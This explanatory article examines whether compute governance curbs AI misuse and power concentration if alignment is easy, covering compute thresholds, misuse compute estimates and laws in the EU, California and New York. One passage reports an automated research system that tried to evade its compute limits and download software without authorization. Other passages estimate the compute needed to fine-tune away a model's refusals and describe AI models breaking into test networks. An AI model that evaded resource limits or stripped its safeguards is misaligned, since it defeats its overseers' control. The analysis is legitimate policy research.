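# Does compute governance limit misuse and power concentration if AI alignment turns out to be easy?

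## What is compute governance, and what would a world with easy alignment look like?

Compute governance means using knowledge of computing hardware, or control over it, to influence how people develop and use artificial intelligence. "Compute" refers both to the hardware, mainly specialized chips in large data centers, and to the amount of calculation it performs. Governments practice compute governance when they restrict exports of AI chips, require developers to report very large projects, or pay for computers that university researchers can use.

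Supporters often defend these measures as insurance, because nobody knows how hard it will be to build very capable AI systems that reliably do what people want. They argue that control over compute is worth having either way. The case for slowing development is fairly direct if the problem turns out to be hard, since the danger then comes from the systems themselves. If it turns out to be easy, the danger comes from the people who give the systems orders, and controlling hardware needs a separate justification.

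### How AI systems use compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks. Each contains a very long list of numbers, known as weights or parameters, that determines how the system turns an input into an output. *Training* means setting those numbers. The developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. *Inference* means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a computer program.

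Developers count training compute in *FLOP*, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, so FLOP measures an amount of work, not a speed. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 (*International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a standard unit when counting mixed stocks of hardware, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. One H100 would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Twenty thousand would need about two months at full speed, and longer in practice. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts the power draw of a cluster that size at more than 25 megawatts,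 not counting networking, storage and cooling.

Inference as a whole uses most of the world's AI compute, and a company that serves millions of users needs thousands of chips. But Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen. Running one copy is therefore a much smaller and less conspicuous project than training a frontier model. This difference matters most for models with *open weights*, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them. Once people have downloaded the files, the developer cannot take them back.

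### Four properties and three functions

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best input for regulators to target because it has four properties that the others mostly lack.

Compute is *detectable* because large clusters occupy buildings the size of several football fields, draw about as much power as a town and go through lengthy permitting. It is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm remains available to everyone. It is *quantifiable* because inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, while no comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team. It also has a *concentrated supply chain*. When the paper appeared in early 2024, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most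 advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only one Dutch company, ASML, could build.

These properties are matters of degree. A government could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, though at extra cost. Satellite images of a data center also reveal very little about what its computers are doing, because most data centers host ordinary computing too. To learn more, a regulator needs reports from the owner, which raise worries about privacy and trade secrets.

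On this basis the paper assigns compute governance three functions:

- *Visibility* means seeing who develops and uses advanced AI. For example, a law could require cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet, to report any customer who uses enough compute to train a frontier model.
- *Allocation* means influencing who gets compute and for what. A government might pay for a public computing center so that university researchers can run experiments they could not otherwise afford.
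- *Enforcement* means blocking forbidden uses. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data with one another, which would stop a buyer from joining thousands of them into a machine fit for a very large training run.

Some of these measures already exist in law, such as training thresholds, which attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Others still need basic research. The paper reports disagreement among its many authors about which of its proposals would be desirable, and it lists the concentration of power among the risks of carrying them out badly. It also acknowledges that compute governance works less well on small deployments, particularly where the weights are already public.

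### What "easy" means

An AI system is *aligned*, in the narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses this definition, which leaves open whether what those people want is good.

There is disagreement about how difficult it will be to align much more powerful systems. Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, proposed a scale of difficulty that builds on an informal one by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic. Each level is defined by the least demanding method that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and the balance of power.

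| Level | What is enough to align the system | Main source of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special; even superhuman systems follow the commonsense meaning of their instructions | Misuse, and reckless choice of training goals |
| 2–3 | Careful human feedback in training, with AI-generated feedback added at level 3 | Crude goals that leave out much of what people want |
| 4–7 | AI-assisted oversight, inspection of the model's internal workings, contained experiments | Systems that deceive their overseers |
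| 8–10 | New theory or an entirely different kind of AI; at level 10, nothing | Systems that defeat every attempt to correct them |

In an easy-alignment world, which corresponds to levels 1 to 3, ordinary methods make even very capable AI do what its operators intend. The scale does not show which level matches reality. In 2023, Martin judged that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, needed methods between levels 2 and 3, and said its successors might need more.

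AI systems can still go wrong when alignment is easy. A follow-up article, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, compares work at these levels to high-stakes software debugging, in which quick fixes succeed if developers apply them consistently. In its example, an automated research system tried to get around limits on its use of processing power and to download software libraries without authorization. Its designers had given it only the objective of completing research, with no limit on resources. The system was not deceptive, its operators caught the problem, and better instructions would have prevented it.

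Better instructions do not prevent harm when the person giving them intends it. Martin argues that the risk of people misusing aligned AI does not depend on how hard alignment was to achieve, so misuse makes up a larger share of the total risk when alignment is easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. If loss of control adds another 20 points, misuse is a fifth of the total risk. If easy alignment cuts those 20 points to one, misuse is five sixths of the total, although its risk is still 5 percent.

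Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung go further and argue that successful alignment can increase the risk of misuse. A would-be dictator can use an AI to carry out a long plan if it obeys him, but not if it pursues its own goals. They are writing about AI that outperforms humans at virtually every intellectual task, and they think whoever controls such a system could easily come to dominate others, because it would give them more power than any present technology does.

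Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment increases the risk of misuse in practice, because its techniques are general-purpose. Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and those refusals ought to work well if alignment is easy. But the same feedback training that teaches a model to refuse can teach it to comply, and a small amount of further training can remove the refusals a company has put in. The link between alignment and misuse is not true by definition, since, as they point out, alignment need not mean obedience to one person. If a system served the interests of everyone whose interests count morally, it would have nobody left to harm.

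The strength of the objection depends on who holds the weights. Easy alignment may be a real protection against an ordinary customer of an AI company, who sends requests to a model on the company's computers and cannot retrain it unless the company offers that service. It protects much less against someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights, and hardly at all against the people who run the company, since they decide what the model refuses.

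### How the choice of strategy shifts

How hard alignment is also affects what governments should do with their control over compute. Most proposals for governing transformative AI follow one of three broad strategies. Under *Cooperative Development*, many developers follow national and international rules and prioritize defensive uses of AI, such as better cybersecurity and vaccines, over offensive ones. Under *Strategic Advantage*, one country or a small alliance races to build aligned AI before its rivals and uses its lead to keep dangerous systems in check. Under a *Global Moratorium*, states jointly halt development beyond a certain capability level, for instance by capping training compute and controlling sales of advanced chips.

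If alignment is easy and transformative AI is decades away, Cooperative Development looks best. Trustworthy systems for defense would be plentiful, laws would have time to mature, and no single project could cause a catastrophe by falling into the wrong hands. If alignment is easy but transformative AI is less than about five years away, the case for Strategic Advantage is stronger. Racing makes agreements harder to reach, attackers may get powerful tools before defenders have adapted, and a dominant project could contain the damage. Strategic Advantage is also inherently the riskiest strategy, because the outcome depends on how whoever runs that project behaves, and because a country that has started an arms race will find it hard to stop. A moratorium makes most sense if alignment is very hard and time is short, because it then makes no difference who builds the system first.

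A moratorium can also make sense in a world where alignment is easy, if the technology arrives within a very few years. An attack often needs only one capable group, while defense requires hospitals, banks, utilities and governments to change how they work, which they do slowly. A delay gives them time to adapt, whether or not the AI is obedient. But a slowdown that binds careful developers and misses careless ones would hold back the defenses that Cooperative Development relies on.

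These rankings are judgments. They assume that all three strategies are feasible and that the person comparing them has no initial preference, which is rare. They show that the same control over chips can support a shared set of rules, a pause that binds everyone, or one government's lead over all others. The term "compute governance" covers all three, so someone who fears concentrated power will want to know which one a given measure supports.

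### The insurance claim and its three tests

Set out in steps, the insurance claim runs as follows.

1. Nobody can yet tell whether alignment will be hard or easy.
2. If it is hard, compute governance helps, because governments can use it to slow or stop the training of systems that no one knows how to make safe.
3. If it is easy, the same infrastructure helps, because it limits misuse and keeps power from concentrating.
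4. The costs, in money, privacy and lost innovation, are smaller than the expected benefit.
5. Therefore compute governance is worth building before anyone knows which world is the real one.

An argument about easy alignment mainly concerns premise 3. Insurance can be worth buying even if it pays out in only one case, as fire insurance does, so the conclusion could still hold if compute governance were merely useless in a world with easy alignment. The conclusion is harder to defend if compute governance does harm in that world.

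A little algebra makes the difference plain. Let *p* be the probability that alignment is hard, *H* the benefit of compute governance in that case, *E* its net effect on misuse and power concentration if alignment is easy, and *C* the other costs, which society bears either way. Building it is worthwhile when

*pH* + (1 − *p*)*E* > *C*,

which, as long as *H* is larger than *E*, is the same as *p* > (*C* − *E*)/(*H* − *E*). Take *H* = 10 and *C* = 1, purely for illustration. If *E* is 2, the policy pays at any value of *p*, and this is what supporters mean when they call it worth having in both worlds. If *E* is zero, it pays once the chance of hard alignment exceeds 10 percent. If *E* is −5, because the controls end up helping someone to seize or keep power, the chance must exceed 40 percent, and the supposed insurance has become a bet on alignment being hard.

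Premise 3 also groups together several dangers that might call for opposite remedies. Separating them by whom the controls would have to restrain makes the premise easier to judge.

**The outside misuser** is a criminal, a terrorist group or a lone individual with no AI laboratory. To get a capable model, they have to rent computers, subscribe to a company's service, steal weights or download open ones. Compute governance limits this kind of misuse if it keeps dangerous capabilities out of their reach, or delays their access long enough for defenders to prepare.

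**The company leader** already lawfully has the chips, models and staff. Rules about who may rent a data center do not constrain someone who owns one. The risk depends on whether outsiders could notice and stop a covert bid for power, such as the AI-enabled coups some researchers warn of, and on whether compute policy leaves rivals and customers strong enough to resist an open bid.

**The head of government** commands the agencies that would operate the controls. Sastry and colleagues address their proposals to authorities that are "ideally legitimate", but the test concerns authorities that are not legitimate or stop being so. Compute governance passes only if it still binds the person in charge of it and does not become a means of entrenchment, which is using present power to make one's own removal much harder. A register of cloud customers that helps the police find a terrorist also lets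 a president see which opposition groups rent computers, and from whom.

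## How much compute does misuse need?

Hardware controls can stop an outside misuser only if the plan takes enough hardware for someone to notice or withhold it. The amount varies by many orders of magnitude, depending on what the misuser does with a model. Someone might train a frontier model from scratch, or *fine-tune* an existing one, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Most people who misuse AI just run a finished model, and how much hardware they need depends on whether they run one copy or thousands at once.

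| What the misuser does | Compute needed | Kinds of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a frontier model | About 10^26 FLOP, or tens of thousands of chips for months | A state builds its own model for cyberattacks or weapons research |
| Fine-tunes an existing model | About 10^18 FLOP to change its behavior, far more to teach it hard new skills | Removing refusals, imitating one person's voice |
| Runs one copy | A laptop for a small model, a few dozen data-center chips for a large one | Fraud, phishing, fake images, propaganda, a single break-in, advice on a weapon |
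| Runs thousands of copies at once | Thousands of chips | Mass surveillance, drone swarms, attacks on many targets at the same moment |

Very few people who misuse AI need to train a frontier model. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects that until 2027 only "highly capable state actors" will have the resources to build their own offensive models, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. It expects everyone else to use existing models. Limits on training can still affect these other groups indirectly, because someone had to train the models they use.

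The compute needed for fine-tuning varies enormously. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a piece of text a little shorter than a word). Removing the refusals from a model with 30 billion parameters, using a generous ten million tokens of examples, would therefore take about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 does that much arithmetic in half an hour at full speed, though it may take several chips to hold the model in memory. By contrast, xAI used roughly 10^26 FLOP on the later training stages of its Grok 4 model, about as much as on the first stage, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). A misuser who only wants a model to obey needs about as much compute as in the first example, but making the model much better at difficult work may take an amount closer to xAI's.

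A machine big enough to run one copy of a model can also handle many requests at once, so it can run a small team of *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Running thousands of agents continuously on hard problems requires a data center, or a rented share of one.

### Small campaigns on old chips

Much of the misuse documented so far needs only one copy of a fairly small model. In *Small models, big threats*, a study from the American policy research organization RAND, Puri (2026) estimated how small the model and the machine running it can be. Puri took test results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and averaged each model's scores on six tests of skills such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. The model size needed to average 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year, roughly from 2024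 to 2025. The best model averaged 52 percent. Puri acknowledges that developers sometimes tune their models to the tests, so small models may not have become useful in practice quite as fast as their scores rose.

The study then estimates the compute that AI would need to produce the content for four kinds of campaign, each based on a real case:

- **Disinformation.** Around the Brexit referendum, 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks.
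- **Phishing.** In 2015, criminals who posed as employees of the networking company Ubiquiti tricked its staff into transferring more than $46 million. The simulation has a model write about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees.
- **Voice cloning.** One model transcribes what the victim says on the telephone, another writes a reply and a third speaks it in the voice of someone the victim knows, all within a second or two.
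- **Deepfakes.** A model produces about 100,000 fake nude images for blackmail, a number based on the early downloads of an app called DeepNude.

Puri measured how much computation common open models used for a single image, sentence or stretch of speech, and scaled the result up to a whole campaign. Nobody knows how long each message would be or which model an attacker would pick, so Puri repeated the calculation with many values and kept the range that covered 95 percent of the outcomes. Puri then raised the upper end tenfold to allow for steps the calculation leaves out, such as researching the victims.

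Ten V100s, data-center chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017, would provide more than enough compute for every campaign, even under these raised estimates. A buyer could find them on eBay for a few thousand dollars, and US export controls did not cover them.

A frontier training run uses more than 100 million times as much compute as the disinformation case. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. At the top of Puri's ranges, a 30-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, which comes to 6 × 10^17 FLOP. One H100 at full speed would finish in ten minutes.

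These estimates cover only making the content, and they assume that the content is good enough. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models under 30 billion parameters, the largest in the study, can run such campaigns successfully. The evidence is fairly good for political persuasion, where one experiment found models with as few as 7 billion parameters as persuasive as many larger ones. The evidence for phishing is indirect. Puri cites an experiment that used Claude 3.5, a closed commercial model, and infers that small open models can now do the same because several have overtaken it in a popular ranking. The phishing simulation also assumes that the attacker already controls company email accounts, and gaining that control may well be the hardest part.

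A regulator might respond by lowering compute thresholds until they covered campaigns like these. To see what else such thresholds would cover, Puri estimated the compute for five ordinary jobs in business and research, and concluded that each needs more than any of the campaigns. But by the figures in the study's appendix, two of the jobs need less than the disinformation campaign, whose inputs imply at least 10,000 TFLOP (one TFLOP is 10^12 FLOP). The appendix lists a day of transcription in a 20-person call center at 10 to 100 TFLOP, and a day of phishing detection for a 1,000-person company at 100 to 1,000. The phishing-detection figure appears to contain an error, since the appendix counts 800,000 tokens, but 1,000 employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens would receive ten million in total.

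The claim holds up better for the larger jobs. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 100,000 to a million TFLOP, and training one recommendation engine takes one to ten million. The disinformation campaign takes at most 600,000 before the study adds its safety margin. The study is therefore still right that a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop a good deal of ordinary biology and online retail. The limit would affect those users first, because they rent or buy their chips openly, while a fraudster can make do with a desktop computer.

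### What attackers used in 2026

Attacks in the fall of 2026 match Puri's account. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used programs that let a model plan and carry out a break-in by itself, which security specialists had designed to test defenses. They ran these programs with cheap, capable open models or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers. One of the programs, Artex, reportedly played a part in a breach at the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

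Attackers can use open models or resold access to a company's model without a computing project that an inspector could find. An open model can run on a modest machine that the attacker owns or rents. With resold access, the model runs in the AI company's data center, where one attacker's requests are hard to pick out from those of millions of customers, so catching the attacker depends on how the company screens its accounts.

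The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already have obtained. AI made the attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper to run. The agency judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the programs left enough traces to be easily detected, at least for now. Its report is therefore strong evidence about common attacks, but less so about what a grave attack would require.

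Open models may be less useful for serious attacks. In 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that an independent evaluation found the Chinese open model Kimi 2.5 competitive with the leading closed models on structured security tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting new flaws. An attacker could close that gap with more compute only if extra compute can make up for a weaker model. Anthropic found in its own misuse data that the most dangerous users differed from others in the techniques they asked its models for. The company expects the software that attackers build around a model to become a better warning sign than those techniques, but the number of chips an attacker uses doesn't reveal either the techniques or the software.

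### When quantity matters

The amount of compute may still matter, mainly for misuse more serious than fraud and routine hacking. A person with enough chips can run more agents at once or let each one reason for longer.

A few agents can write propaganda, but watching a whole population takes many more, because someone or something has to look at every message and camera feed. An attacker also needs many agents to disable a country's hospitals, banks and power companies on the same night, and attacking them one at a time would warn the rest. Puri accepts that scale makes mass surveillance and automated drone swarms worse, and that metering compute would help against them. According to the study, however, other harms do not depend on scale. The Brexit campaign was small, and a person who used AI to design a deadly pathogen might cause a catastrophe with very little compute.

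Hardware could matter more even when the misuser has only one target, because recent models do better when they can use more computation on a problem before answering. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training compute, though the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. The gains are largest on tasks that take people a long time or have answers that a computer can check, such as programming.

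This affects the value of stolen or downloaded weights. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimates that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run "millions" of copies of it. If the model needs 100 times more inference to perform at its best, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many. Anyone who steals the weights or downloads an open model still has to pay for that inference. Ord concludes that the spread of weights would matter somewhat less than it does now, because large-scale use would depend on having the hardware.

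Ord expects the opposite for misuse that depends on solving a few hard problems. Someone trying to obtain a chemical or biological weapon needs only a few answers and can use a lot of compute on each, so more models become good enough for the purpose. Inference is also easier to spread across locations than training, which works best with the chips in one place, because separate copies of a finished model can run in different buildings or countries. He therefore thinks that customer checks, data-center monitoring and export controls on chips would do less to contain the spread of AI if progress came mainly from inference.

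### What a serious break-in costs

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how far extra reasoning helps models with hacking. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models from late 2025 and earlier far larger token budgets than testers normally allow. Each doubling of the tokens raised the success rate by about the same amount. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, and AISI later found that newer models still improved with budgets above 100 million.

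So longer reasoning improves capability, at least in this field. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost about $10, and none reached $60. Since each equal gain requires doubling the tokens again, the hardest tasks could in principle become too expensive for an ordinary criminal, but better models keep lowering the cost. According to AISI, by spring 2026 the strongest models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the same collection with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens.

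A harder test in November 2026 more closely resembled a serious attack. It used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many of the best practices for defense and has no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The fastest break-in took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. The median was 15.4 hours and $168. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that a model first completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

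AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests run with the models' safeguards against hacking switched off, and warns that the results do not reflect public use. Both models are also closed, so outsiders cannot retrain them on their own computers. For now, the safeguards and the closed weights protect the public better than the price of compute does. That protection would end if someone stole the weights, or once open models, which trail the best closed ones, reached the same level.

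A rough calculation suggests that hardware could still hold back an attacker who wants to break into many networks at once. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and the whole $168 went on chips, the median break-in used 84 chip-hours, or five or six chips for 15 hours. Breaking into 10,000 such networks would cost about $1.7 million. To do it all within the same 15 hours, the attacker would need roughly 55,000 chips, more than twice as many as the 20,000-chip cluster that could train a frontier model in a few months. No cloud company would rent that many to a stranger without noticing. Spread over a year, the same 10,000 break-ins would need fewer than 100 chips.

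Control over compute would make it hard for an outsider to attack many targets at once. A slower attack would give early victims time to warn others and software companies time to fix the flaws, which could keep a series of expensive incidents from becoming a national emergency. Compute controls offer much less protection against someone who needs to succeed only once, as a group with a biological weapon might.

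## What do training-compute thresholds catch?

The European Union, California and New York have each set a legal training-compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Most misuse takes far less compute than these thresholds, so they can limit it only through what they require developers to do before misuse occurs.

### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which include any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure before a model exists, so the Act uses compute as a stand-in. It presumes a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, text as of July 27, 2026). The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic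 risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025, a study for the Commission's research service).

A developer whose model crosses the line has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it may contest the presumption by arguing that the model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. On its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, the Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

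California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, sets out two levels of duty. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it, such as its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights from theft. The law's civil penalties apply only to these larger companies, and not to a start-up that crosses the compute threshold.

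SB 53 treats a single incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. This definition covers a terrorist who asks a model how to make a pathogen. It seems to leave out a hacker who directs the model closely throughout an attack, and it expressly excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

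New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, instead largely copies California's definitions and duties. It adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office, which can write further reporting rules.

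| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the fuller duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | No fixed number of days in the Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
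| Largest fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties apply since August 2025, with full enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The EU's rules have the strongest enforcement powers. Since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The two state laws face a political threat because President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New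 York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

### Counting the compute in an open model

With the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, anyone can estimate a model's training compute if its developer has published two numbers:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the compute in FLOP, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

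Many recent models use a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. For these models, *N* should include only the *active* parameters, the ones that process a given token.

Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, is a useful test. It has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. By Moonshot's figures, the company trained an earlier version on 15.5 trillion tokens and then continued with about 15 trillion more. The estimate is therefore

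*C* ≈ 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3.05 × 10^13) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Kimi K2.5's training compute is below the EU's threshold by a factor of 1.7 and below the two American thresholds by a factor of 17. An estimate that mistakenly counted all trillion parameters, instead of only those active for each token, would be 1.8 × 10^26 operations, which is above all three thresholds.

The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practices tasks and the developer rewards good results. If Moonshot had used as much compute on that stage as on the first, as Ord reports xAI did for Grok 4, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25. Kimi K2.5 would then fall under the EU's presumption but stay far below the thresholds in California and New York. An outsider can't tell from the published figures whether it crosses the EU threshold.

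Erben and colleagues describe a second method, based on the hardware. A regulator multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the run. Twenty thousand H100s at 40 percent of full speed would perform Kimi K2.5's 5.9 × 10^24 operations in about nine days and reach 10^26 in almost five months. A regulator can check the two methods against each other only if the developer or its cloud provider shares the records. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing thresholds rely on figures that developers report themselves, and no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of verifying them.

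### How a duty on developers reaches misusers

A threshold can still make misuse harder if the law requires developers above it to take precautions and they keep the weights private. Tests may reveal before release that a model can help with a biological weapon, and the company can then delay the release, screen its customers or train the model to refuse such requests. Good security stops a criminal or a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model and removing its refusals.

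Catching a developer with a compute threshold probably achieves less than the list of duties suggests. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety plans voluntarily. The law doesn't prescribe any particular safeguard. A large company complies by writing a plan that covers the required topics and then following it, so the law mainly makes it harder to drop a precaution quietly. The EU goes further by requiring developers to reduce systemic risks, and it can block a model from the European market if they fail.

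Most of this protection disappears once a developer publishes the weights, because users can then remove the refusals and the developer no longer sees what they ask. The duty to protect "unreleased" weights in the two state laws no longer applies. Neither an order to withdraw the model from sale nor a report of a serious incident can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Tests are still useful if the developer runs them before publication, since it may respond to a bad result by keeping the weights private or leaving dangerous material out of the training data. But developers don't have to run those tests on models that fall below the threshold.

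The laws don't regulate the person who removes the refusals as a developer either. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. The fine-tuning example in the previous section took 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, and the threshold is about 55 million times higher. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), someone who modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5 that would be about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a million times what the fine-tuning needs.

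### Is compute a good enough proxy for risk?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that training-compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker's central objection is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so any fixed threshold soon picks out the wrong models. One of the paper's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later.

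The parameter counts in those two models' names exaggerate the difference in compute because they leave out the training data. The developers report training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Llama, the better model, had 22 times fewer parameters but used only about five times less compute. That is still a large drop for a single year, and better training methods keep producing such drops.

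Hooker also points to ways of improving a model that barely show up in its training compute:

- **Inference.** Longer reasoning improves results without any more training, as it did in AISI's hacking tests.
- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". A student with 30 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of such answers needs about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the EU's threshold, although its skills partly come from the teacher's much larger training run.
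- **Fine-tuning.** A few good examples can bring out abilities about as cheaply as they remove refusals.

Counting rules can close some of these gaps. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to a model's parameters, with specific exceptions. For distillation, it's unclear how much of the teacher model's compute to count, and a company that collects answers from a rival's public service wouldn't know how much compute the rival used. Inference compute is harder to include because most of it is used after release, in amounts that depend on the user.

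Heim and Koessler (2024), whose paper is also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect measure of risk but defend it as a first filter. A regulator uses the threshold to decide which models deserve a closer look, then uses tests and risk assessments to decide what safeguards each one needs. Compute suits the first step because it correlates with capability, is easy to measure and is available early, often before training begins. Capability tests are more informative, but they take time and can't be run until the model exists. Even Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a primer for policymakers that draws on Hooker's work, grants that outsiders can verify compute and apply the measure to many systems.

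The defense of thresholds as a filter deals much better with false alarms than with misses. If a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money and the closer look corrects the mistake, but a dangerous model that it misses gets no closer look. Most of Hooker's examples are misses, and so is any open model below the threshold that turns out to be good enough for a serious attack. The EU can fill this gap by designating such a model, if someone notices it in time. SB 53 has no equivalent power, though its preamble acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and could require another law.

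The European study, which Heim also co-wrote, is more cautious. It still calls compute the best measure available before release, but warns that the link between capability and the first stage of training has weakened as developers rely more on inference and synthetic data. It recommends thresholds for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models and advises against using them to track a particular level of capability. This is an important concession for misuse, because an attacker only needs a model that is good enough, which may not be among the most advanced.

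### Moving the line

Most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision, along with a procedure for rebutting the presumption. A technology industry group complained that the Commission's package of amendments to EU digital law had left the "outdated compute threshold" unchanged (Euronews, 2025). By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months, but the Commission had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The 10^25 threshold was still in the law when the new enforcement powers began in August.

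Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26, according to Ansari. Raising the threshold once would not keep the number of covered models low for long. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a median of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. It also estimates that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch only about 14 to 16 new models a year.

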